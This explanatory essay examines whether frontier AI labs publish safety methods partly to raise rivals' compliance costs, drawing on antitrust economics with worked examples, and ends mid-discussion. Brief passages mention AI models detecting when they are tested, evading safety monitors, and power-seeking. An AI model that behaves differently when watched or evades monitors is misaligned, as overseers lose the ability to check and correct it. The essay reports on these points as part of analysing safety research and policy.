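# Publishing AI safety methods to set industry standards and raise rivals' costs

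## Why a company would give its safety work away

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three fund work on safety methods, which are techniques, tests, tools or written policies meant to reduce the harm an AI model may do. They publish much of this work, so anyone can use it, including direct competitors. Publishing may benefit a lab commercially, because regulators, customers and standards bodies (organisations that write technical rules which firms, buyers or laws may adopt) sometimes come to expect a whole industry to do what one company already does. Less careful competitors must then spend money to catch up. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for the general strategy of profiting by increasing competitors' costs more than one's own. It is an open question whether any frontier lab publishes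 with this in mind.

It is hard to explain why competing AI companies would give away their safety work unless they get something in return. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that the labs are private firms with every incentive to beat one another, whatever their charters promise, and that the race may push them to skimp on safety. Safety research requires salaries and computing time, and a competitor can use the published results without paying for either. Publishing a safety technique can also help competitors improve their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, but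 it also made chatbots much more helpful.

### What the labs publish

Labs publish research as formal papers and as posts on their own sites. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, a research post from January 2026, addresses a weakness of safety tests. A model can often detect from oddities in the set-up that it is being tested, and its behaviour then reveals little about how it behaves in ordinary use. The post describes ways to make the tests more realistic, adds 70 test scenarios and reports results for newer frontier models.

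Petri is testing software that Anthropic published in October 2025. One AI model, the "auditor", simulates a range of situations for the model under test, and another, the "judge", scores the transcripts for signs of trouble such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it on every version of Claude since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a pre-release version and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic's stated reason was that people across the industry would then see the results as neutral and credible. Neutrality matters because companies will resist a shared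 test that belongs to a competitor.

Labs also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic first issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, puts the industry-wide recommendations first and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

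Labs usually publish a report with each major model, often called a "system card". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers the model's training, OpenAI's internal use of it, and its capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also covers safeguards and threat modelling, the analysis of who might misuse the model and how.

Some of this material is easier to turn into an obligation than the rest. A regulator can order a company to write a risk policy, run a test or publish a report before each release, though it can hardly order one to have a research insight. A customer can require the same policies, tests and reports in a contract.

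### Costs, outside harm and standards

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule or standard. Some of it is fixed, so the firm pays it once, however much it sells. Examples are writing a risk policy and building a set of tests, which a lab will run again for each new model but not for each new customer. Other compliance costs are variable and rise with every unit sold. Monitoring how a model behaves in use is one of these, because each further task monitored adds to the cost. In its safety overview of the GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reports that it now monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that its developers did not intend, whenever outside users have the model work with tools, and that this comes "with significant compute cost".

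Whether a safety cost is fixed or variable matters because fixed costs weigh more on small firms. If a set of tests costs $5 million, a company with 100 million users pays five cents per user, while a company with one million users pays $5. A variable cost of five cents per user would affect both equally, at least if they were equally efficient.

Publication removes only part of a competitor's compliance cost. Anyone can download Petri for free, but a lab that must use it still has to pay for the staff and computing time to run the tests and fix any problems they reveal, which can be expensive.

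The argument also depends on the idea of external harm, which is harm to people outside the sale. A business that buys access to an AI model cares whether the model leaks its data or invents facts, and will pay for a more reliable one. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop some other user from making a weapon, since the likely victims are not part of the sale. Felstead allows that labs have some profit motive to develop safe AI where the market demands it or where they fear costly regulation. But the market demands rather little protection against external harm, so a lab that spends heavily on preventing it bears a cost that its customers may never repay and that a competitor can avoid.

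A lab that spends heavily on safety has a reason to want a common requirement even if it doesn't want to hurt its competitors, because the requirement removes the advantage they get from skimping. This makes it hard to tell whether a lab that asks for a common standard is trying to protect the public or its own profit margins.

A common requirement can be a de facto standard, a formal standard or a law. A de facto standard is a practice that most buyers or firms expect although no law or standards body requires it. Frontier safety frameworks were becoming one by early 2024. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. A firm that ignores a de facto standard may lose business or reputation, but it breaks no rule. A formal standard is a written technical rule from a standards body, and is usually voluntary unless a contract or statute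 makes it compulsory. A law binds every firm within its reach and carries penalties. In practice these overlap. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them for safety, but Delaney and colleagues observed in 2024 that standard-setting organisations had yet to define in detail what that meant. A company that already had a working test could offer it to those organisations.

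### What the labs had published by 2024, and what has changed

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server, where researchers post papers before journal publication, for safety terms in titles. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the single best-fitting category, using a language model to check their choices.

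| Line of research | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better use of human judgement in training, including on outputs that people struggle to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
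| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a model's pursuit of power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Models that accurately report what they believe and how they reason | 3 |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI with stronger grounds for trust, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately flawed models for use in experiments | 1 |
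| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The top two lines account for 50 of the 80 papers. To explain the pattern and allow for unpublished research, the study also examined what a company stands to gain from each kind of work in terms of reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. It left out the values of staff and leaders because it is hard to predict which research those values would favour, and because profit may count for more as the stakes grow. Its analysis therefore doesn't separate commercial motives from sincere ones. It also covers only the reasons for doing research, and a lab can have good reasons to do research but none to publish it.

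Delaney and colleagues saw opposing incentives for companies to work on interpretability. A company that understands its models better than its competitors do would have an advantage under strict rules on explaining AI decisions, but companies might also fear that progress in the field could bring such rules sooner. On safety evaluations, they suggested that companies may prefer to develop the tests themselves so they can shape them to their own benefit. This could be harmless, as when a test fits a company's existing workflow, but it could also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. An easy test would add little to competitors' costs, so a lab that helps write the standard may be seeking leniency for itself rather than trying to burden others.

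The study also lists reasons not to publish. Publication can help competitors, foreign governments or people trying to defeat a safeguard, and sometimes a research team doesn't want the trouble of writing a paper. Work on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay private. The public therefore sees only part of the work, probably weighted towards what is easy and low-risk to share.

Since July 2024, the two empty rows in the table have gained counterparts in the labs' regular reporting. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra is close to what the study called control, since the company presents it as an extra layer of protection in case the model misbehaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a long chapter on whether monitors can catch bad behaviour, including a section on evading them. It also reports tests for unintended communication between AI agents and evaluations by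 outsiders, among them the UK institute. Delaney and colleagues had expected work on control to grow if researchers outside the companies showed it was promising, but were more doubtful about multi-agent safety. A new count of papers would miss some of this work, which appears in model reports, software and blog posts.

The labs also share safety work in other ways. Felstead cites a 2025 joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI, and a March 2025 information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A lab that wanted only its largest competitors to have a safety method could share it with them privately. Publishing the method also gives it to academics and smaller developers, and lets regulators and customers see it.

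The legal setting has changed most since 2024, when much of the regulation the study discussed was still a prospect. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The strategic explanation

Under this hypothesis, a lab publishes a safety method it already uses, and regulators, customers or standards bodies come to expect the method of every developer. Less careful rivals then pay to adopt it, and the lab gains if their costs rise by more than its own. This can fail at any step. For example, nobody else may adopt the method, or rivals may meet the standard more cheaply than the lab that set it. A lab may also profit from a standard without having planned to, so the profit alone doesn't show that it published for that purpose.

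A lab might equally publish to build a reputation that wins customers, to recruit researchers, or because it is sincerely worried about what a careless developer could do.

The labs' own statements support the first two steps better than the third. Anthropic writes that it hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards, and that such policies would in time become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. On its policy page, it calls for risk governance that is "exportable". Anthropic was therefore open about wanting others to adopt what it published. It does not mention benefiting from the costs this would impose on them, though a company with that aim would have little reason to announce it. Its account also shows how the second step can stall. Anthropic put its current safeguards in place alone and at what it considers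 reasonable cost, but it found government action slow and doubts that one company could manage the strictest measures by itself. Until other labs are expected to take the same precautions, the careful lab bears a cost that its rivals avoid.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and two of the risks it disclosed to investors are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. As quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the standards it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors", and regulators could use its disclosures to hold it to stricter requirements than less transparent companies face. These statements deserve only moderate weight, because the risk section of a filing is meant to list what might go wrong and companies have legal reasons to include many risks. The filing itself, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026),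 also describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives sincere concern some legal basis at Anthropic but doesn't remove the profit motive.

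## How raising rivals' costs works

The strategic explanation depends on the claim that a firm can profit from a requirement that raises its own costs. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, economists worked out when this is true, mostly in arguments over antitrust (competition) law. Their examples come from coal, oil, aluminium and airlines, but the reasoning applies wherever competing firms must meet the same standard.

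### Wages in the coal mines

Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the Chicago School of antitrust, mentioned the idea in passing in a 1956 article. They argued that a monopolist generally can't gain more power by imposing extra restrictions on its customers, because it would have to offer them something in return. As Hylton notes in *A Note on Director & Levi (1956)*, they allowed that this might not hold for restrictions that burden rivals more than the monopolist.

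Oliver Williamson explained how raising rivals' costs can work in a 1968 study of American coal mining. The background was a lawsuit in which a small coal operator accused the miners' union and the large operators of conspiring to put small mines out of business, partly through an industry-wide wage contract. Large mines could benefit from higher wages because they relied more on machinery and small mines more on labour, so the same wage increase added more to the cost of a small mine's coal. Suppose wages are $1 per ton at a large mine and $3 per ton at a small one. A 20% raise then costs the large mine 20 cents a ton and the small mine 60 cents. If the raise pushes the market price up by 40 cents, the large mine is better off paying the higher wage.

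The union and the operators also asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for mines that sold coal to the government, as the trial court recounted in *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966). A jury had found for the small operator, but in *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the result because of the judge's instructions about this lobbying. Williamson's mechanism doesn't depend on whether there was a conspiracy, because a wage contract can hurt small mines even if no one intends it to.

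In *The Impact of Unionization on the Entry of Firms* (1992), Chappell, Kimenyi and Mayer looked for the same effect in 323 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1977. They compared each industry's rate of new-firm entry with the share of its workers in unions, allowing for profits, growth, capital needs and other influences on entry. In 78% of the industries, small firms were more labour-intensive than the four largest firms, meaning they spent a larger share of their revenue on payroll. Among these industries, the more unionised ones had less entry. Among the rest, the relationship was less than half as strong and could have been due to chance. This pattern fits Williamson's model, but the data can't show how unions deter entry. New firms may avoid industries where their own workers are likely to unionise, even if the large firms aren't trying to keep them out.

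Henderson (1977) similarly considered whether support for the federal coal-mine safety laws of 1966 and 1969 was due to militant miners or to the laws' value as a barrier to entry.

### When the dominant firm gains

Steven Salop and David Scheffman turned cases like these into a general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Each rival is too small to influence the price, and it produces until one more unit would cost more than the price. The dominant firm serves the remaining demand, and the more it sells, the lower the price.

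Now suppose a rule raises everyone's costs. The rivals produce less at any given price, which leaves more buyers for the dominant firm. If that firm keeps its output where it was, total supply shrinks and the price rises. Its profit is:

profit = (price − average cost) × output

If a rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost, the firm's profit rises even if its output stays the same. Salop and Scheffman's condition is sufficient for a gain because the firm will change its output only if that adds to its profit. It isn't strictly necessary, since a rule that doesn't meet the condition at the old output may still raise profit at a different one.

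The condition compares the increase in rivals' marginal cost with the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. Rivals decide how much to produce based on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, so they cut back when it rises. The dominant firm's average cost matters because the firm has to pay its own increase on everything it sells. The ideal rule for the dominant firm adds a lot to the cost of its rivals' last unit and little to its own total cost.

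The effect on price also depends on how easily buyers can do without the product. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, Salop and Scheffman's formula for it comes to:

price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × R)]

Here D is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, R is the percentage by which rivals' output grows for the same price rise, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The price rises by the whole of the rivals' extra cost if buyers purchase the same amount at any price (D is zero), and hardly moves if they leave at the slightest increase (D is very large). With D at 1, R at 2 and s at one half, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost, so the dominant firm gains if its rivals' marginal cost rises by more than twice as much as its own average cost.

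### An example with two firms

Frontier AI has a few large competitors, so a market with two large firms, a leader and a rival, matches it more closely than one with many tiny rivals. The two firms are in Cournot competition, meaning each chooses how much to produce while taking the other's output as given. The price is 100 minus their total output.

The leader's profit is its output times the gap between the price and its unit cost. That profit is largest when:

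leader's output = (100 − leader's unit cost − rival's output) ÷ 2

The same formula holds for the rival with the names swapped. Solving the two together gives:

leader's output = (100 − 2 × leader's unit cost + rival's unit cost) ÷ 3

price = (100 + leader's unit cost + rival's unit cost) ÷ 3

In this market each firm's profit per unit equals its output, so its total profit is its output squared. Both firms start with a unit cost of 20. A rule then adds 2 to the leader's unit cost and 10 to the rival's.

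| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's unit cost | 20 | 22 |
| Rival's unit cost | 20 | 30 |
| Leader's output | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Rival's output | 26.7 | 20.7 |
| Price | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| Leader's profit | 711 | 822 |
| Rival's profit | 711 | 427 |

The leader pays 2 more per unit, receives 4 more and sells more units.

The output formula shows that, in this market, the leader's output and profit rise only if the rival's cost increase is more than twice the leader's. If the rule added 5 to the leader's cost and 10 to the rival's, the leader would still earn 711. If it added 5 to both, each would earn 625.

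Salop and Scheffman's condition gives the same answer. If the leader kept its output at 26.7, the rival would cut output by half of its cost increase, or 5 units, and the price would rise by 5. The leader gains because this price rise is more than its own cost increase of 2 per unit.

Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 205. The rival loses 284 and the leader gains 111, so the market as a whole loses about 379. That figure excludes any harm the rule prevents. If the rule spared outsiders more than 379 worth of harm, it would be worth having even though the leader profits from it.

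### What the general model leaves open

In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), a draft of a journal article published the following year, Salop and Scheffman built a more general model in which a firm controls something that affects everyone's costs, such as a regulation, the price of an input or the level of advertising that others have to match. The condition for profit is the same, but the effects on everyone else are hard to predict.

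The price can even fall if the rule makes rivals' output more responsive to price, because a dominant firm that charged a high price would then lose more sales to them. Rivals' profits can rise if the rule adds more to their marginal cost than to their average cost, since the higher price may then more than cover the rule's total cost to them. Salop and Scheffman describe such cases as closer to collusion than to predation. Even at a higher price, the total of consumer surplus and profits can rise if production moves from a higher-cost rival to a lower-cost dominant firm. But a higher price always hurts consumers in the model, and the total falls if the dominant firm doesn't expand its output.

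The model includes a term for effects outside the market, but Salop and Scheffman expect these effects to be unimportant when a regulation affects only that market. This simplification is reasonable for many rules but poor for safety rules, which exist largely to protect people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

### Why it can work better than predatory pricing

Predatory pricing means selling below cost until a rival leaves the market, then raising the price. In the two-firm market, the leader would have to price below the rival's unit cost of 20. At a price of 15, buyers would want 85 units. If the leader supplied them all, it would lose 425 in each period and also give up the 711 it used to earn. It would recover this money only if the rival left and stayed away, which would let it charge 60 and earn 1,600. A rival that expects the leader to stop because of the losses has good reason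 to stay. A large predator also loses money faster than a small victim because it sells more.

Raising the rival's costs avoids most of these problems. In the example, the leader's profit rises as soon as the rule takes effect, while the rival is still in business, so the leader doesn't need a large cash reserve. The rival also has no reason to expect the leader to change course. Salop and Scheffman add that a firm can often make a cost increase irreversible, which is hard to do with a low price. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it. They later showed that even a firm with no influence over the market price can benefit, since its rivals' higher costs may push the price up anyway.

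The comparison makes the strategy look a little better than it is, because it leaves out the money a firm usually has to spend to get a rule adopted. Rivals can also spend money to block the rule.

### Fixed costs

The 2 and the 10 in the example are variable costs, but much safety work, such as writing a risk policy or testing a new model, is a fixed cost. Fixed costs don't affect how much a firm chooses to produce, but they do affect whether it's worth staying in business. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that this effect alone can make the strategy profitable. They also observe that the costs of complying with regulation typically don't depend on output.

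Suppose three firms compete in the same market as before, each with a unit cost of 20 and a fixed cost of 300. Each produces 20 units, the price is 40, and each earns 400 before its fixed cost and 100 after it. A new rule then adds 150 to every firm's fixed cost. If all three stayed, each would lose 50, so one leaves. The other two each earn 711 before fixed costs, as in the two-firm market, and 261 after fixed costs of 450. Each remaining firm's profit has more than doubled, even though the rule raised all three firms' costs equally.

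The result depends on how much the rule costs each firm. A rule that costs less than 100 drives no firm out and reduces all three firms' profits. One that costs between 100 and 311 removes one firm and benefits the other two. Between 311 and 411, one firm still leaves, but the other two earn less than before the rule. Above 411, only one firm can stay in the market, and it would keep almost 889 if the cost were just over 411. Hviid and Olczak conclude that a firm that could choose the amount would raise everyone's fixed costs just enough to have the market to itself.

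The strategy works because each firm's exit raises the remaining firms' profits by more than the last exit did. Before fixed costs, each firm in this market earns 256 with four firms, 400 with three, 711 with two and 1,600 with only one. Fewer firms share the profits, and they compete less fiercely. Hviid and Olczak prove that whenever profit per firm follows this pattern, as it does in most standard models of competition among a few firms, a firm gains by raising fixed costs just enough to drive one firm out, provided that it stays in the market itself.

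That proviso is the weak point. The three firms are identical, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them leaves. Hviid and Olczak assume that only one firm can trigger the cost increase. Its rivals infer that it wouldn't have done so unless it meant to stay, so one of them leaves, though with more than one rival it remains unclear which. Real rivals may not leave, particularly if they have patient investors and can wait for someone else to go. The costs must also be ones that a firm can avoid by leaving, since money already spent gives no firm a reason to go.

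If the reasoning holds, the firm that stays in the market may be the less efficient one. In a two-firm market with no existing fixed costs, for example, a firm with a unit cost of 23 could gain by raising fixed costs enough to drive out a competitor with a unit cost of 17.

A firm can therefore gain from a common standard that raises its own fixed costs as much as its rival's, or even more. In the two-firm example, which used variable costs, the rival's increase had to be more than twice the leader's. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that a firm arguing for a rule against its own apparent interest may be hoping for fewer competitors. A lab gains nothing this way from a rule that costs too little to drive competitors out or keep new ones from entering.

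### Bidding for a rule

Regulation is an attractive way to raise rivals' costs because rivals must comply with it, although they can lobby too. Hviid and Olczak cite Sharon Oster's 1982 study, which gave the example of American brand-name drug makers who lobbied in the 1970s for rules that put generic producers at a disadvantage.

*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats the contest over a rule as an auction. Firms bid by spending on lobbying, lawsuits, expert reports and campaign contributions, or by making believable threats to spend. Consumers are assumed not to take part because organising would cost them too much. In the version that Salop and colleagues find most interesting, each side is willing to bid up to what it stands to gain or lose. The firms that want the rule then win only if they gain more than the other firms lose,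 so a rule passes only if it raises the industry's total profit.

The two-firm example fails this test because the leader gains 111 from the rule and the rival loses 284, so the rival would outbid the leader. Even if the rule cost the leader nothing, it would have to add more than 32 to the rival's unit cost before the leader's gain exceeded the rival's loss, and an increase of 40 would shut the rival down. The three-firm example passes because the two survivors gain 161 each, or 322 together, while the firm that leaves loses only the 100 it was earning. On these assumptions, an industry is more likely to end up with a rule that removes a marginal competitor than with one that only reduces a stronger competitor's profits.

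Salop and colleagues also show that the rule a firm prefers depends on how much it must spend to win. Suppose a harsh version of a rule would bring the firm 100 and cost its rivals 80, while a milder version would bring it 90 and cost them 50. If the firm can win just by threatening to outspend its rivals, it prefers the harsh version. If it must pay slightly more than they would, it prefers the milder one, which leaves it with about 40 instead of 20. Among all possible rules, a firm that has to pay would choose the one that maximises the profits of the whole industry. A cartel would choose the same rule, but here the firms have made no agreement.

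New entrants are the cheapest rivals to exclude. An established firm has spent money it can't recover and has income to defend, so it will fight hard. A potential entrant has less to lose and bids less, but keeping its output off the market raises the price just as effectively. AI developers that don't exist yet are probably even easier to exclude, since they can't lobby at all.

A dominant firm may even back a rule that permanently raises its own marginal cost, because the higher cost can weaken smaller rivals' opposition to the rule. Those rivals oppose a rule less if they expect prices to stay high afterwards, and a firm that has committed itself to expensive equipment, such as smokestack scrubbers, has less reason to cut its price.

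The most useful part of the analysis for judging motives is a one-way test. If a rule couldn't plausibly both raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters extra profit, one can set aside that motive for their support. If it could, the question stays open, because the same rule may correct a real market failure and also enrich some producers. Salop and colleagues noted that there had been very little empirical work on which explanation matters more.

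### A legal test and an objection to it

A firm's gain doesn't show whether competition has suffered. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts decide this in two steps. A court would first ask whether the firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs. If so, it would then ask whether those higher costs let the firm raise its own price above the competitive level.

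*Exclusion and Antitrust* explains the test with an example from the aluminium industry. In 1914 Alcoa allegedly signed contracts with electric utilities that barred them from supplying power to its rivals. If the rivals could have bought enough power elsewhere without paying more, the contracts would not have injured them, and the inquiry would end there. If the contracts did raise some rivals' costs, other producers, imports or substitutes such as stainless steel might still have stopped Alcoa from charging more. In that case the contracts would have harmed those rivals but not consumers.

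Krattenmaker and Salop designed the test mainly for contracts between firms and their suppliers, but it also applies readily to standards. The rule in the two-firm example passes both parts of the test because it adds 10 to the rival's unit cost and raises the price from 46.7 to 50.7. It would fail the second part if enough suppliers not bound by the rule could hold the price down. In AI, competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, might have that effect.

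One criticism was that rivals can defend themselves, for example by paying suppliers not to exclude them. Krattenmaker and Salop reply that the payment would itself raise the rivals' costs. They add that much of the injury falls on consumers, who take no part when firms bid over exclusion.

Liebeler objects in *Exclusion and Efficiency* that the test would condemn a lot of useful conduct, because all property rights raise somebody's costs. An orange grower who puts up a fence makes oranges more expensive for the neighbour who used to take them, and Ford's costs are higher because it can't use General Motors' factories. If General Motors had to share them, its own costs would rise instead. "The real question is which rivals' costs should be raised", and Liebeler thinks the test offers no way to answer it. He also doesn't think courts can tell what the competitive price would have been.

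Liebeler also complains that the test gives too little weight to efficiency. Krattenmaker and Salop would excuse exclusion only if there is no other way to achieve overriding benefits, and they doubt that courts should hear that defence except in extreme cases. Liebeler prefers the rule of reason, under which courts weigh how much a practice harms competition against how much it helps, with market share as the main sign of market power.

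Safety standards illustrate his concern. A standard that improves a product will often also raise rivals' costs and the product's price, so it can meet both parts of the test and still leave buyers better off. Market share isn't much better at distinguishing harmful standards from beneficial ones. In the two-firm example, the leader's share rises from 50% to 58%, but it could have risen by the same amount if the leader had built a better product. Neither the test nor market share can replace an estimate of what the standard achieves.

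### Scheffman's view after twenty years

Scheffman, who worked for the Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, grew cautious about his own theory. *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, which he wrote with Higgins, traces part of that caution to a case the agency brought against the eight largest oil companies. The agency alleged that the companies had bought too much crude oil to drive up its price and squeeze independent petrol sellers. Scheffman's job was to find an economic theory that could support the allegation. He found a sound one, and the companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and hints about how to shut them out. But the theory didn't fit the facts. The independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more petrol.

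Scheffman and Higgins still consider the logic valid, and they think a dominant firm would generally do better by raising its rivals' costs or excluding them than by predatory pricing. Their main criticism is that the theory doesn't help distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary competition, which also hurts rivals. For example, bringing out a better product, which nobody wants to forbid, may force other firms to spend more on research.

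The historical record gives the theory limited support. Krattenmaker and Salop reinterpreted several old antitrust cases as examples of raising rivals' costs, but Scheffman and Higgins judge that Krattenmaker and Salop didn't prove this for most of them. A study of Standard Oil's dealings with the railroads has held up better, but it required a great deal of evidence. Scheffman and Higgins find it striking that so few complaints have led to credible evidence of serious harm to competition, given how loudly injured rivals tend to protest.

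They make one exception, for firms that misuse government or legal processes to shut out competitors, including by misusing patents when standards are set. They find the evidence on these practices good enough to justify more attention from enforcers. This part of the theory is the closest to AI safety rules, though publishing a method and openly arguing for its adoption is very different from the abuses they describe.

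Elsewhere they see little need for enforcers to look for cases, because victims will come forward. But "there are so many false positives" among these complaints, since rivals complain as readily when a competitor has outdone them as when it has unfairly raised their costs. A lab's protest against a safety standard is therefore good evidence that the standard would cost the lab money, but weak evidence that it would harm the public.

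## When publishing a safety method helps or hurts the publisher

Publishing a safety method makes a common standard more likely, because regulators and customers can see that the method exists and works. It also makes the standard cheaper for rivals to meet, which hurts a leader that hopes to profit from their higher costs. Whether publishing helps the leader depends on which effect is larger.

### Publishing compared with secrecy

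In the two-firm market described earlier, each firm starts with a unit cost of 20 and a profit of 711. Suppose a standard would add 2 to the leader's unit cost. If the leader has kept its method secret, the rival has to work out its own way to comply, which adds 10 to the rival's unit cost and raises the leader's profit by 111. If the leader has published the method, the rival's unit cost rises by only 6, and the leader's profit rises by 36.

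The leader would like to get the standard while keeping its method secret, but that is unlikely, since a regulator can hardly require a practice it has never seen. Suppose the chance of a standard is 10% if the method stays secret and 60% if the leader publishes it. The expected gain is then 11 from secrecy and 22 from publishing. These chances are assumptions, but with the gains as given, publishing is the better choice if it makes the standard at least a little more than three times as likely.

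The result depends heavily on how much publication helps the rival. If publication cuts the rival's added cost to 3, the leader loses 18 when the standard passes, because the rival's added cost is no longer more than twice the leader's. With a 60% chance of a standard, publishing beats secrecy only if the rival's added cost remains at least slightly above 5.

A published method can also help a rival even if no standard follows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made everyone's chatbots more useful. Suppose the method lowers the rival's costs in its ordinary business by 1 per unit, with or without a standard. The leader's expected gain from publishing then falls from 22 to about 4, and the leader does better by keeping the method secret.

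Publication may also reveal how far ahead a lab is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure gives a competitor a reason to slow down. But the competitor may also infer that the lab has built a model advanced enough to find the hazard, which makes catching up more valuable. Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they have the strongest incentive to keep quiet. This risk applies more to research findings and test results than to a written policy, which need not reveal much about a lab's models.

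In the same model, a lab whose only reward for disclosing is a lower risk of accident will disclose only if the warning reduces risk by more than the faster race adds. This no longer holds if the lab receives an outside subsidy for disclosure. The same is presumably true of profit from a future standard, which could make publishing worthwhile for the lab even if publishing reduced safety.

### Two starting points

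The calculation so far assumes that neither firm uses the method before the standard arrives, but labs often publish methods they already use. If only the leader uses the method, its unit cost is 22 while its rival's is still 20. It then earns 642, which is 69 less than it would without the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in practice, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

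From this position, any binding rule that costs the rival something raises the leader's profit, because the leader is already paying its own share.

| Rival's added unit cost under the standard | Leader's profit | Change if neither firm took the precaution before | Change if the leader already took it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 822 | +111 | +180 |
| 6 | 747 | +36 | +105 |
| 3 | 693 | −18 | +52 |
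| 2 | 676 | −35 | +34 |

Publishing is also less risky for a leader that already takes the precaution. With the same probabilities as before, its expected gain is 18 from secrecy and 63 from publishing. Even if publishing cuts the rival's cost to 3, the expected gain from publishing is 31, still more than from secrecy.

A lab's starting point therefore affects what one can conclude about its motive. Suppose a lab campaigns for a rule requiring everyone to take a precaution that it doesn't yet take. In this market, the lab can profit only if the rule raises its rival's costs by more than twice as much as its own, so if it is campaigning for profit, it must expect the rule to burden its rival heavily. A lab that already takes the precaution would profit from the rule even if the precaution cost its rival half as much as it costs the lab, so its support is weak evidence that it wants to burden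 the rival.

The lab's earlier decision to bear the cost alone is more informative. On these numbers, it would have been a poor investment in getting a rule passed. A leader that adopts the method and publishes it has a 60% chance of earning 747 and a 40% chance of earning 642, for an average of 705. That is slightly less than the 711 it would earn by doing nothing. To break even, it would need about a two-in-three chance of a standard, or a higher chance if it had to wait years for the rule. Still, a lab may adopt a precaution to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, so bearing the cost alone doesn't prove that it is public-spirited.

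Once a standard is certain, publishing can't make it more likely, but it still cuts the rival's cost from 10 to 6, which reduces the leader's profit by 75. A lab with only the strategic motive would then stop publishing, unless the rule was still vague enough for the lab's method to fill in the details, as the European Union's AI Act was in 2024.

All of this assumes that buyers don't care about the precaution. If some buyers choose the leader because it is more careful, a common standard takes away that advantage, and the leader may prefer no rule.

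### Why a firm might hold back an invention

In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) asked whether a firm would develop a better method if it knew the regulator would react. His examples come from environmental regulation, where officials often set a standard hoping that industry will invent a cheap way to meet it.

In the model, a regulator first announces a standard that applies to every firm. The firms then do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator looks at the results and revises the standard to the level it considers best for society. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Because the regulator can't commit to its original standard, a firm that finds a cheap way to comply can expect a stricter standard.

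Puller calls this the ratchet effect, and it gives firms a reason to hold back inventions. But a stricter standard also raises competitors' costs, which gives firms a reason to innovate. A firm stops innovating at the point where the benefits of a little more innovation equal the costs:

own savings + gain from rivals' higher costs = loss from a stricter standard + loss from rivals copying + cost of research

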